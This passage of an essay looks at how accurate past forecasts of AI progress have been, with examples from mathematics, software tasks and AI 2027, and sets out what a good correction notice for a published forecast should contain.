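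Mathematicians were not much better prepared. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes interviews with more than 20 of them at a conference in July 2026. Many had found AI helpful only in limited ways and seemed to expect it to keep complementing them. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was confident that AI would surpass professional mathematicians very soon. These predictions can't be scored because nobody gave a date or a probability, but events since then have been closer to Tsimerman's view.

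On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 problems, including 90 of the 500 most prominent open problems in mathematics, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026). If those 500 problems had a half-life of 100 years, mathematicians would be expected to solve about three or four of them in a year, so solving 90 equals about 26 years of work at the old rate.

OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, which means they solved roughly 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not published a list of the problems they failed to solve. That list would be more useful to forecasters than another hundred proofs, because they could use it to work out which kinds of problem are still hard for AI and make predictions about the rest.

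Counts of solved problems can also overstate recent progress. Quanta Magazine reported that 111 entries on an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős moved from open to solved in the 20 months up to August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier.

In 2000, Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, made a long-range forecast that came closer than most. He predicted that computers would completely transform mathematical research within a century, as The Decoder recounts. He also expected a brief golden age in which computers did the routine work. He was right about the direction. But his deadline was about 2100, so nothing that happened in the first 25 years could have shown that he was wrong, and the forecast would have been little help to a university deciding in 2005 how many mathematicians to hire.

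People are discussing the mathematics forecasts because AI did so well, which may also make experts look worse at forecasting than they are. Forecasts for hydrogen, for example, get less attention. AI is also unusually strong where a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can complete software tasks about 20 times longer when they are easy and cheap to verify than it can on METR's tests. The author had expected a gap of about four times. A mathematical proof in a form that a computer can read is among the easiest kinds of work to verify. Experts who predicted slower progress on proofs than actually happened have therefore given only weak evidence that they are also too slow in their predictions about AI running a hospital ward, where a bad decision may take months to show.

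### What the errors have in common

World population and global temperature were predictable over decades because each depends on a large stock that changes slowly. Computing power was predictable because its trend held. Forecasters did badly on prices, individual countries, anything that depended on a government's next decision, and how soon people would adopt a technology that worked. In AI, test scores have been fairly predictable over a year or so, but revenue, breakthroughs and the effect of AI on its own development have not.

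Past projections have erred in both directions. Modellers expected solar power to grow more slowly than it did and nuclear power to grow faster. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated the pace of progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen. Within AI, the early pioneers' forecasts were decades too early, and Hinton's forecast about jobs was also too early, but most recent surprises about raw ability have been that it improved faster than expected. A publisher should therefore correct its dates for ability and adoption separately. Bringing every AI date forward in response to what happened in 2026 would probably make the dates for ability more accurate and those for adoption less accurate.

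Accuracy over two years is a poor guide to accuracy over 30. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' scores on short-range questions and their estimates of the major risks by 2100 was close to zero, so ministers can't cite the best short-range forecasters as evidence that the risk is either low or high. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will depend on one man's judgement and will still cover only eight years.

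Small errors also grow over time. Suppose a forecaster thinks some AI ability doubles every seven months when it really doubles every six. After two years, her forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5, and most people would still call it good. After 30 years, if the trend somehow continued, it would be too low by a factor of about 380. Climate projections avoid this because warming grows roughly in proportion to total emissions, so a modest error in the rate produces only a modest error in the projected warming.

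We have little history for testing methods that project AI 30 years ahead. Research on AI began in earnest in 1956, so only two complete 30-year periods have passed, and nobody in either was extrapolating from systems like today's. A correct two-year forecast can justify trusting the same people's next two-year forecast of the same quantity. For 2056, a report has to rely on arguments instead of a track record, and its authors should say so.

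### What a good correction notice contains

Most publishers correct a forecast by printing a new one without explaining the change, so readers can't tell whether it came from new evidence, a better model or a mistake. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) does better. It explains why Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI good enough to replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland and colleagues had put his median at November 2027. A shift of about two years in roughly eight months is a good reason not to plan around the latest date too precisely, but a reader who sees only that date won't know about the shift.

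A notice should also admit mistakes that make its authors look worse. *AI 2027*'s February grading disclosed an error in a graph originally shared with readers. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the correct curve, but 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve readers had seen. The grading included both numbers, which is right, because people had relied on the wrong graph.

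Wording needs correcting as carefully as numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report that had mixed up votes and probabilities. The corrected version, quoted in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), keeps the 23% figure but makes a quite different claim with it, that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to describe progress as rapid.

The Institute could print the following notice about its Millennium forecast, assuming that a verified proof resolves the question even before the prize is awarded.

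| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Original claim | "Experts estimate a 10% chance" by 2027; survey of August and September 2025 |
| What happened | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| Score | 0.81, against 0.83 for a rule based on the historical rate |
| Cause | Many panellists expected that AI would need a new design, or relied on how rarely people had solved such problems |
| What else this affects | Forecasts by the same panel that depend on AI making discoveries in fields where computers can check the answer |
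| What it does not affect | Forecasts about adoption, which depend on regulators, budgets and staff |
| New forecast | The panel's fresh estimate for the next comparable milestone, with the old one beside it |
| Who checked | A named person outside the Institute |

The two rows on what the error affects take the most work, and most notices leave them out. One wrong number rarely matters much to a health minister, but she needs to know whether the faulty assumption behind it also supports the chapter on hospital cyberattacks, where AI agents can likewise check for themselves whether a break-in has worked. If it does, the authors should revise that chapter too, without waiting for an attack to expose the error.

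The old edition should stay online, unchanged except for a link at the top to the correction notice. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent website that follows the scenario's predictions, keeps the original claim, the evidence for and against it, and every change of verdict on the same page. It also lists in advance what evidence would change the verdict again, so readers can check whether a correction is due.
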